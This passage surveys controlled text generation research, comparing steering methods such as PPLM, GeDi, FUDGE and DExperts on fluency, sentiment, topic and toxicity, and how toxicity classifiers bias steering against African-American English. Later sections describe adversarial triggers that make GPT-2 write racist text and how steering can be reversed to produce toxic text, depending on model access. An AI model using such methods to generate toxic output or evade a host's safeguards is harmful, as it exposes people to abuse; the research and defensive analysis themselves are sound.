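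Many recent studies use a language model as the judge. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared the ratings of one such judge, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with their own blind ratings of about 1,200 texts. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for whether the text contained the requested concept and 0.62 for fluency, both rated on a three-point scale. It was only 0.46 for whether the text followed the instruction. For example, when the instruction was "Explain a belief", the model accepted a definition of the word "belief", which the human raters considered a poor answer. Macocco and colleagues also found that the share of different words in a text (Distinct-1 computed on a single text) tracked the judge's fluency ratings more closely than perplexity did.

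### Fluency at different control strengths

Comparing methods at one setting can't show whether one is better or just steers harder. Gu and colleagues therefore varied the control strength of PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts on GPT-2 medium, from zero to just before the text broke down. They generated 50 texts from each of two prompts that GPT-2 rarely continues positively, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". For every setting, they plotted perplexity against positivity, the average probability that a classifier trained on film reviews gave to the label "positive".

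Perplexity rose with positivity for all four methods. To compare the curves, the researchers fitted a straight line to a smooth part of each and reported the slope. They repeated the test with PPLM's original 15 sentiment prompts and had every method sample from the ten most probable tokens. The last two columns describe the setting they chose as best for each method on those prompts.

| Method | Slope, two difficult prompts | Slope, 15 prompts | Positivity at best setting | Perplexity at best setting |
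|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, unsteered | | | 51.1% | 41.7 |
| PPLM | 137 | 127 | 76.2% | 62.2 |
| GeDi | 82 | 94 | 65.7% | 58.5 |
| FUDGE | 72 | 54 | 72.9% | 48.6 |
| DExperts | 65 | 68 | 74.1% | 51.2 |

A slope of 137 means that perplexity rises by about 14 points when positivity rises by ten percentage points. Perplexity rose most steeply for PPLM and least steeply for FUDGE and DExperts. The "best" settings are less reliable than the slopes because the researchers chose points far below the fitted line, and some points lie there by chance.

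The sampling rule affected perplexity as much as steering did. On the two difficult prompts, unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.8 when it sampled from the top 10 tokens, 45.6 with the top 100 and 58.0 with the top 200. PPLM sampled from the top 10 in that test, which gave it the lowest perplexity of the four methods, 36.2 at its best setting. Human raters nevertheless gave PPLM the lowest fluency score, 2.73 out of 5, and gave DExperts, which had a perplexity of 59.4, the highest, 3.46. This comparison is rough because the raters scored each method's texts in a separate batch, but ranking the methods by perplexity clearly gave the wrong order.

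The ranking changed for topic control, which Gu and colleagues measured by counting words from topic lists. Each extra listed word raised perplexity more for FUDGE than for PPLM on all six topics tested. On military text, the increase per word was 20.2 for FUDGE and 9.4 for PPLM. But the same lists steered the text, so a method could score well by forcing in listed words. Yang and Klein had scored topic control with a separate list not used for steering, and FUDGE did better than PPLM on it.

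### The wrong word at the wrong position

Gu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to steering at positions where the attribute doesn't belong. In one of their examples, PPLM steers a text beginning "The potato" toward military topics. At a low strength, it writes about a popular European vegetable. At three times that strength, it writes "one of the world's first", after which GPT-2's own top candidates include "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits". PPLM's top candidate is "war", and the text goes on to call the potato one of the world's first war weapons. It soon degenerates into "it was war war for war".

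Their remedy, CAT-PAW, adjusts the control strength before each token. Its simpler version adds up the base model's probabilities for a list of words related to the attribute and divides the total by a threshold τ:

f = Σᵢ p(wᵢ | prefix) / τ

The program then multiplies the control strength by f. For military text steered with PPLM, τ was 0.01, so the program steers at a tenth of the normal strength when the listed words have a total probability of 0.001, and at three times the normal strength when their total is 0.03. In the potato example, CAT-PAW lets the model write "one of the world's first major crops". The passage later mentions the British navy, where "navy" was already among GPT-2's most likely next words.

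For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words. After "The fruit", the base model favors "tastes", which is not on the list, so the program steers weakly. After "The fruit tastes", the base model favors "awful", which is on the list, so the program steers strongly and turns the sentence positive. A second version of CAT-PAW replaces the list with a small trained network that predicts how relevant the next word will be to the attribute.

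The word-list version reduced the slope on the two difficult prompts by more than half for every method. PPLM's slope fell from 137 to 57, GeDi's from 82 to 36, DExperts' from 65 to 30 and FUDGE's from 72 to 18. The reductions on the 15 other prompts were smaller, though only slightly for PPLM. The trained network also reduced the slope, but usually by less, perhaps because its training labels were noisy.

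Human raters noticed less improvement in fluency. PPLM's score rose from 2.73 to 3.03, but the other methods gained no more than 0.05. The raters did find the texts somewhat more positive. On a scale from −100% to 100%, where 0 means the text is unrelated to the attribute, FUDGE's average rose from 8.8% to 22.7%. Human readers therefore found even the improved texts only mildly positive, although the automatic classifier rated their positivity at about 58%.

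CAT-PAW also has more settings to tune. For sentiment, the best thresholds ranged from 0.0005 for GeDi to 0.05 for PPLM. Word lists are unreliable when words have several meanings, as many military words do. "Tank" can be a container and "company" a business, so the program may strengthen the steering in a passage that isn't about war. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit attributes such as a clickbait style, which no list of words can capture.

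### Setting the strength from uncertainty

Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, adjust the strength without a word list, using the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely probability is spread across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. When entropy is low, one token has most of the probability, and replacing it is likely to damage the sentence. Steering is safer when entropy is high, because several words would fit.

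In a test with the chatbot model DialoGPT, entropy averaged 3.0 for prepositions, 4.8 for nouns and 5.0 for adjectives, which supports this reasoning. Auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have" are an exception, averaging 5.1.

At each step, the program takes the most probable candidates and computes one entropy from the base model's probabilities and another from the classifier's scores. It turns each entropy e into a weight, w = 1 + 1/(1 + e), and combines the two models:

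steered probability ∝ p(token | prefix)^w_LM × p(a | prefix, token)^(ω · w_C)

Here w_LM is the base model's weight and w_C is the classifier's. Both lie between 1 and 2, and the more certain model gets the larger weight. For example, if the base model's entropy is 0.2 and the classifier's is 2.2, the weights are 1.83 and 1.31. Shin and colleagues used greedy decoding, for which only the ratio of the two exponents matters, so these weights have the same effect as a fixed exponent of 0.72ω on the classifier. If the entropies are reversed, the equivalent exponent is 1.40ω. The effective exponent always stays between half and twice ω, whereas CAT-PAW can reduce steering almost to nothing.

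The published formula may allow much less variation. Before computing the entropy, it applies softmax to the candidates' probabilities instead of their logits, which makes the resulting values nearly equal. With ten candidates and a softmax temperature of 1, the base model's weight could vary only from 1.303 to 1.310. Unless the program calculates the weight differently, ECO decoding would be almost the same as using a fixed exponent.

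Shin and colleagues made the methods easier to compare by tuning ω for each one until an automatic grammar score matched that of the unsteered model. They then compared accuracy. They tested FUDGE and two systems with built-in classifiers, Director and DASC, on everyday conversations. The chatbot had to express an emotion or perform a dialogue act, such as asking a question.

| Method | Emotion, fixed strength | Emotion, ECO | Dialogue act, fixed strength | Dialogue act, ECO |
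|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 77.0% | 81.0% | 41.1% | 46.4% |
| Director | 79.9% | 82.8% | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| DASC | 74.7% | 75.7% | 42.6% | 47.2% |

ECO decoding added at most 1.5% to the time per token, and three human raters preferred its replies. For emotion control with Director, the average rating out of 5 rose from 2.82 to 3.19 for accuracy and from 2.75 to 3.15 for how sensible the reply was. With Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the same conversations rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, though it rose by 2.7 points on a second dataset. Prompting alone gave Llama 2 an accuracy of 76.3% on emotions, with slightly worse grammar.

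Researchers have applied the same idea to activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength for each input, because a fixed strength steers some inputs too much and others too little.

### Twelve systems under shared conditions

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods with their own prompts and classifiers. Lorandi and Belz instead ran 12 published systems, each with its default settings, on the same four datasets (about 7,200 prompts in total) and scored control with three classifiers. The "zero-shot" models received an instruction without examples.

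| System | Sentiment accuracy | Perplexity (sentiment) | SLOR (sentiment) | Topic accuracy | Seconds per sentiment sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 74.6 | 12.01 | 84.3% | 0.35 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 98.9 | 11.55 | 84.0% | 2.84 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot | 90.7% | 46.8 | 12.93 | 55.6% | 1.91 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, zero-shot | 79.8% | 1,910.9 | 12.66 | 45.9% | 1.37 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 29.9 | 12.90 | 72.1% | 37.42 |
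| BOLT | 63.6% | 17.0 | 13.23 | | 22.80 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 128.8 | 10.69 | 62.0% | 14.69 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | 64.9 | 11.92 | | 0.19 |

GeDi controlled sentiment better than PPLM, but its text was less predictable. Each system was tested at only one setting, so the results don't establish which would control sentiment better at equal fluency. For example, BOLT, which learns adjustments to the logits for each text, had the best perplexity and SLOR on sentiment but barely steered the text.

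The default settings also differ in ways that affect perplexity. PPLM sampled from the top 10 tokens at a temperature of 0.85, which favors predictable words. GeDi sampled from the top 50 at a temperature of 1 with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which discourages them. These settings probably account for much of the gap between 29.9 and 98.9, since the sampling rule changed unsteered GPT-2's perplexity so much in Gu and colleagues' test.

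PPLM had two advantages in the accuracy comparison. Its input began with the attribute's name, so the model was prompted as well as steered. Its topic lists also corresponded to only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest for every system. Its 72.1% is therefore not comparable with GeDi's 84.0%, which covers all four. CAT-PAW's topics were limited in the same way.

CAT-PAW, which is meant to improve on methods like PPLM, did worse than PPLM on both tasks. It ran without the attribute name in its input and, on sentiment, with a step size one-fifth of PPLM's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the regulator. It does show that the default settings don't guarantee an improvement.

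Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with those in the original papers. They found a correlation of 0.31, which is not statistically significant, and concluded that published results may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do. But much of the disagreement comes from DExperts, which scored 50.5% on prompts where its creators had reported 95.4%. Lorandi and Belz list its control strength α as 0.0, which removes the experts' influence in the formula that Liu and colleagues give. Unsteered GPT-2 Large produced positive text 50.0% of the time on such prompts, so the new score almost certainly measures the base model. Without that pair, the correlation is about 0.74, though from only seven pairs.

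The timings are also approximate, because the systems wrote texts of different lengths and the prompted models ran on a faster type of graphics card. PPLM took 13 times as long per sentiment sample as GeDi, which agrees with earlier findings that PPLM is slow.

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialized systems consistently outperform general-purpose models. Their topic results support this, but on sentiment Llama 2 came within two points of the best system and had a lower perplexity. The study used no human ratings, and both prompted models date from 2023, so it can't show how specialized systems compare with current models.

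### Prompting and activation steering on newer models

Macocco and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and three forms of activation steering on Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With each method, they tried to bring one of 60 concepts, such as a color, into replies to general requests like "Tell a story". They prompted the models with instructions such as "You are a chatbot that specializes in" followed by the concept, and fine-tuned them on 400 example sentences per concept.

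Prompting and fine-tuning worked better than activation steering at introducing a concept. When steering did introduce the concept, the text became considerably less fluent, partly because it was repetitive. Steering was also much less effective on instruction-tuned models than on their base versions. When the task was to remove something instead, steering did better than prompting and fine-tuning at making text less toxic.

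Other studies have found a similar pattern. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), text averaged 49.3 for coherence with activation steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting for traits such as personality, but did much worse at imitating public figures. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the difference depends on how specific the request is. On Gemma 2 9B, the best activation method had a combined score of 2.94 for the broadest requests and 1.72 for the most specific, while prompting stayed at around 3.0. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) likewise describes prompting as competitive with common steering methods, and sometimes better, when text quality is taken into account.

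In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) give an explanation similar to the reasoning behind CAT-PAW. They found that a prompt strongly changes a model's activations at some tokens and barely affects them at others. Common steering methods don't reproduce this pattern, so they trained a small model to imitate the prompt's effect by choosing a separate steering strength for each token. It outperformed earlier activation steering methods, especially when they considered only highly coherent texts, and compared favorably with prompting on two of three benchmarks.

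Classifier-based decoding appears less often in these comparisons, but researchers still use it for specialized tasks. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) uses FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes work by Glandorf and colleagues that used FUDGE, alone and combined with fine-tuning, to make Llama 3.1 8B practice chosen grammar points with a learner.

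An and colleagues compared DExperts with prompting on the same model. For politeness, DExperts produced the requested one of three levels in 68.8% of texts with a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 56.7% and 18.6 for prompting. For reading level, DExperts had an accuracy of 35.1%, about the same as guessing among three levels. They used the base version of Llama 3.1, which isn't trained to follow instructions, so prompting was at a disadvantage. They also varied the bonus that their own method adds to the logits of typical words. Accuracy on reading level peaked at a bonus of 1.5 and fell with larger bonuses.

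## Reducing toxic text, and producing it

The PPLM, GeDi and DExperts papers all tested whether steering could stop a language model from writing insults, threats and slurs, which researchers call *toxic* text. Most of the tests relied on Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw developed for online comments, which estimates the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The tests date from 2019 to 2021 and used models such as GPT-2, so their figures are out of date.

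### PPLM against adversarial triggers

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found nonsensical strings of words, called adversarial triggers, that make GPT-2 produce racist text. Dathathri and colleagues generated ten triggers with Wallace's code and used them as prompts, along with three ordinary one-word prompts. They trained a single-layer classifier on comments labeled for toxicity, and PPLM followed the classifier's gradient toward lower toxicity. Four volunteers labeled 50 texts per prompt, with and without steering.

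| Prompt | Toxic, unsteered GPT-2 | Toxic, PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten triggers together | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| "Asians" | 10% | 6% |
| "Jews" | 12% | 4% |
| "Blacks" | 8% | 10% |

Toxicity fell sharply for every trigger, but none of the changes on the ordinary prompts was statistically significant. Across these prompts, 15 of 150 texts were toxic before steering and 10 of 150 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

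The result on triggers may be partly due to their fragility. The search for triggers targets unmodified GPT-2, and PPLM alters the stored keys and values that the model computes from them, so even a change unrelated to toxicity might weaken a trigger. Comparing PPLM with random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from steering away from toxicity.

### A benchmark of ordinary prompts

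For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a larger test, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence openings from web text to use as prompts, averaging about 12 tokens each. Perspective API classed 22,000 of them as toxic. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and the main score is the share of prompts with at least one continuation given a toxicity probability of 0.5 or more. GPT-2 scored 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones.

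This worst-case score makes toxicity look more common than it is in individual continuations. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a score of 48% would mean that about 2.6% of continuations were toxic.

PPLM lowered the score on non-toxic prompts to 17%, compared with 23% for further training on non-toxic web text and 43% for banning a list of swear words and slurs. But PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it, instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text. With 25, its score would probably have been between 17% and 37%. (The upper figure is 1 − 0.83^2.5, which assumes that all prompts are equally risky.) PPLM clearly helped, but the test can't show whether it did better than further training.

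Three other teams ran PPLM on prompts from the same collection. One was Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, who published *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). The last two columns give the worst-case score on non-toxic prompts.

| Study | Base model | Texts per prompt | Unsteered | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 | 25 (PPLM: 10) | 48% | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 25 | 52.0% | 51.8% |
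| Krause and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 10 | 25% | 15% |
| Welbl and colleagues | Transformer-XL, 1.4 billion parameters | 25 | 44% | 25% |

PPLM had almost no effect on toxicity in Liu and colleagues' test. The updates were changing the text, since perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6, so unsuitable settings or a poor classifier could explain the result. When Krause and colleagues retuned PPLM for GPT-2 XL, they chose a step size of 0.20, ten times the value in the original toxicity experiment.

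### GeDi and DExperts

For GeDi's first toxicity test, the Salesforce team trained a guide on comments labeled toxic or non-toxic and used it to steer GPT-2 XL. In the *GeDi* preprint, annotators rated 100 texts per model for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 with a guide trained on the hybrid loss and to 1.13 with a purely generative one. Quality did not fall, averaging 3.23 for unsteered text, 3.44 with the hybrid guide and 3.25 with the generative one.

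For the published version, Krause and colleagues looked for prompts that were not toxic themselves but tended to lead to toxic text. They had GPT-2 XL continue each candidate 32 times and kept the 100 prompts with the most toxic continuations. Three people then judged each new text.

| Base model and decoding | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, GeDi | Toxic, PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, sampling | 49% | 16% | 30% |
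| GPT-2 XL, greedy | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-3, greedy | 57% | 21% | |

GeDi was clearly better than PPLM at reducing toxicity under sampling, but not with greedy decoding. Fluency ratings stayed between 4.07 and 4.47 out of 5 in all these conditions. Neither method helped much on toxic prompts. When Krause and colleagues sampled ten continuations per prompt, at least one was toxic for 98% of toxic prompts without steering, 94% with PPLM and 89% with GeDi.

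They also tested GeDi's two components separately, adjusting the settings to keep perplexity about the same. A RoBERTa classifier found toxicity in 24% of texts with the filter alone, 13% with weighting alone and 8% with both. For sentiment, the filter had accounted for most of the effect. One possible reason is that toxicity often depends on a few words that the guide scores very low, and a large exponent almost eliminates those words without affecting the rest.

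For DExperts, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic comments and an expert on 1.4 million non-toxic ones. They set the control strength α to 2.0 and tested each method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the benchmark, except PPLM, which they tested on 1,000.

| Method | Worst-case score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
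| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |

The anti-expert alone worked well for reducing toxicity, although it had worked badly for sentiment. Moving away from toxic text usually leads to ordinary text, which is all the task requires. Even with experts trained on about 650 comments each, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi.

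Human readers noticed a smaller difference. When they compared pairs of texts from DExperts and unsteered GPT-2, they judged the DExperts text less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than the GPT-2 text, and found the two equally fluent. Most single continuations of harmless prompts are harmless anyway, so often neither text in a pair was toxic.

Toxicity remains a common test for newer steering methods, including Weng and colleagues' TRACE (2025) and the activation steering that Macocco and colleagues compared with prompting in 2026.

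### Why GeDi's guide ended texts early

GeDi's hybrid guide sometimes cut texts off mid-sentence. The *GeDi* preprint suggests that this happened because an unfinished text can always turn toxic later, so the guide rated stopping as safer than any next word.

Even a perfect classifier would favor stopping to some extent. If 5% of the base model's continuations from some point would turn toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of stopping there by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. With an exponent of 30, the factor becomes (1/0.95)³⁰, or about 4.7, and it applies again at every token.

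The team fixed this by adding a bias of 2 toward "non-toxic", which amounts to assuming in advance that the text is probably harmless. Suppose the guide gives "non-toxic" a probability of 0.6 if the text stops and 0.5 if it continues with any other token. At ω = 30, this favors stopping by a factor of (0.6/0.5)³⁰, or about 237. If the base model gives stopping a probability of 0.1%, the weighting raises it to 19%. The bias changes the two class probabilities to 0.917 and 0.881, which cuts the factor to 3.4 and the probability of stopping to 0.3%.

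The filter keeps every token whose class probability exceeds the threshold τ. With the bias, a neutral token scores 0.881, so it would pass at the usual τ of 0.8. The team therefore raised τ to 0.97. A token needs a score of about 0.81 before the bias to reach 0.97 after it, which is almost the same requirement as before.

### What the automatic scores miss

Welbl and colleagues compared PPLM with two simpler methods. One removed toxic documents from the training data. The other filtered the model's output: the model generated up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first that a separate classifier gave a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. On non-toxic prompts, the filter reduced the worst-case toxicity score from 44% to 5%, while PPLM reduced it to 25%. On toxic prompts, the filter reduced it from 87% to 31%, and PPLM to 76%. Combining the filter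 with the strictest selection of training data reduced the scores to 1% on non-toxic prompts and 8% on toxic ones.

To check these scores against human judgment, the researchers had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations per method, oversampling high-scoring texts. Human toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with the automatic scores, so the improvement was real. But high scores became unreliable after strong detoxification, when annotators judged most of the texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

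As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of the texts an imperfect classifier flags are harmless. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, about 9% of the flagged texts are harmless. If only 0.5% are toxic, that share rises to about 69%. Further reductions in the toxicity score may then come mostly from suppressing harmless text.

The texts wrongly flagged as toxic often mentioned particular groups. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the texts with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

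### How classifier bias becomes generation bias

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, describe two causes of the bias in the labeled data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. And because many toxic comments attack minority groups, the names of those groups appear unusually often in text labeled toxic. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity.

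Steering turns this error into a lower probability for harmless words, and the exponent ω magnifies the effect. Suppose two phrases are equally harmless and equally likely under the base model, but the classifier gives one a non-toxic score of 0.90 and the other 0.85. The first becomes 1.06 times as likely as the second at ω = 1, and 5.6 times as likely at ω = 30. GeDi and DExperts contrast two labels, which removes only what the labels share. This bias remains because the dialect and the group names are more common under one label than under the other.

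Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium and measured its perplexity on existing tweets. They used non-toxic tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets that mention minority groups. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those mentioning minorities.

Stronger steering widened the gap. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. The ratio grew to almost 400 as the researchers raised the exponent ω. At GeDi's default exponent of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, and the researchers used 0.3 for their main comparison. The exponent multiplies differences in log-probability, so even a small, consistent bias makes the ratio grow roughly exponentially, and a ratio of 400 doesn't mean the steered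 model writes 400 times worse in one dialect. The growing ratio is still good evidence that the bias increases with control strength.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare each model's text with unsteered GPT-2's. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. All the methods made the text less toxic, but most made it less fluent and all did worse on African-American English. The largest drop was in how well the text stuck to the topic, where annotators preferred GeDi's text only half as often after prompts in African-American English as after prompts in White-Aligned English. The sample was small, and annotators unfamiliar with the dialect may have misjudged quality as well as toxicity.

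Welbl and colleagues found similar side effects from filtering the training data, but did not measure them for PPLM. Filtering made the model worse at predicting all the text they tested. Its predictions worsened more for text about female actors than about male actors, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English. Automatic scores exaggerated differences between the dialects. After filtering, the worst-case score was 22% for prompts in African-American English and 14% for prompts in White-Aligned English, but human ratings showed no clear difference.

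A small change in perplexity doesn't prove that a method is fair, either. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter has at least a probability ε of accepting any given text, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −(ln ε)/n per token. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, that limit is 0.046 nats, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. Yet such a filter could reject 99% of the texts that mention a particular group.

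### Proposed remedies

Xu and colleagues suggest improving the labels, by changing either the instructions to annotators or the categories, and using training methods designed for biased data. They considered the best debiasing methods of the time far from perfect, and better labels cost more. Welbl and colleagues also call for less biased classifiers, along with separate tests for different kinds of toxicity instead of a single score for everything from threats to swearing.

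A developer can also adjust the exponent ω. Stronger steering increases the bias, so the developer can measure both toxicity and dialect performance at several values of ω and choose the lowest one that reduces toxicity enough. This limits the harm but doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

Researchers also disagree about what a model should be allowed to write. Telling annotators a writer's likely dialect or race can reduce bias in labels, partly because members of some groups use reclaimed slurs among themselves without offense. Welbl and colleagues did not give annotators this information. They argue that a language model has no identity and so can't safely use reclaimed slurs, though they accept that some applications may need an exception. Their argument covers only slurs and doesn't justify avoiding the rest of a dialect or the names of groups, which are the failures that Xu and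 colleagues found.

### The same method in reverse

The steering formula can steer text toward undesirable attributes as well as desirable ones. The sentiment experiments steered text in both directions, and a toxicity classifier can likewise make text more toxic. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged this in a short ethics statement. They described such risks as inherent in general-purpose technologies and judged that their work would do more good than harm, without estimating the size of either.

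Steering toward toxicity adds less danger when there are other ways to produce toxic text. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, unsteered GPT-2 wrote toxic text after many harmless prompts, and further training on toxic documents raised its worst-case score on those prompts from 48% to 77%. Reversed steering also has legitimate uses. For example, Zhao and colleagues' experiment with rare toxic stories shows how developers could search for failures that ordinary sampling would seldom reveal.

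An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. PPLM needs the model's activations and gradients, which anyone can get by running an open-weight model (one whose parameters are published). A company that hosts a model on its own servers can keep them private. GeDi and DExperts need only next-token probabilities, and both greatly reduced GPT-3's toxicity even though OpenAI's interface returned only a partial list of them. Krause and colleagues raised GeDi's exponent from 30 to 90 to make up for the missing tokens.

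A hosting company can therefore block this kind of steering by returning only text, without token probabilities. Users could still generate many texts and select among them, but they couldn't reweight each token. Even when a company provides probabilities, steering from outside requires a new request for every token, with the text so far as the prompt, so the company can monitor the text as it develops.

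Access also determines how well steering works as a safeguard. A hosting company can apply it to every response, and users cannot switch it off. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the program can restore the base model exactly by setting the control strength to zero.
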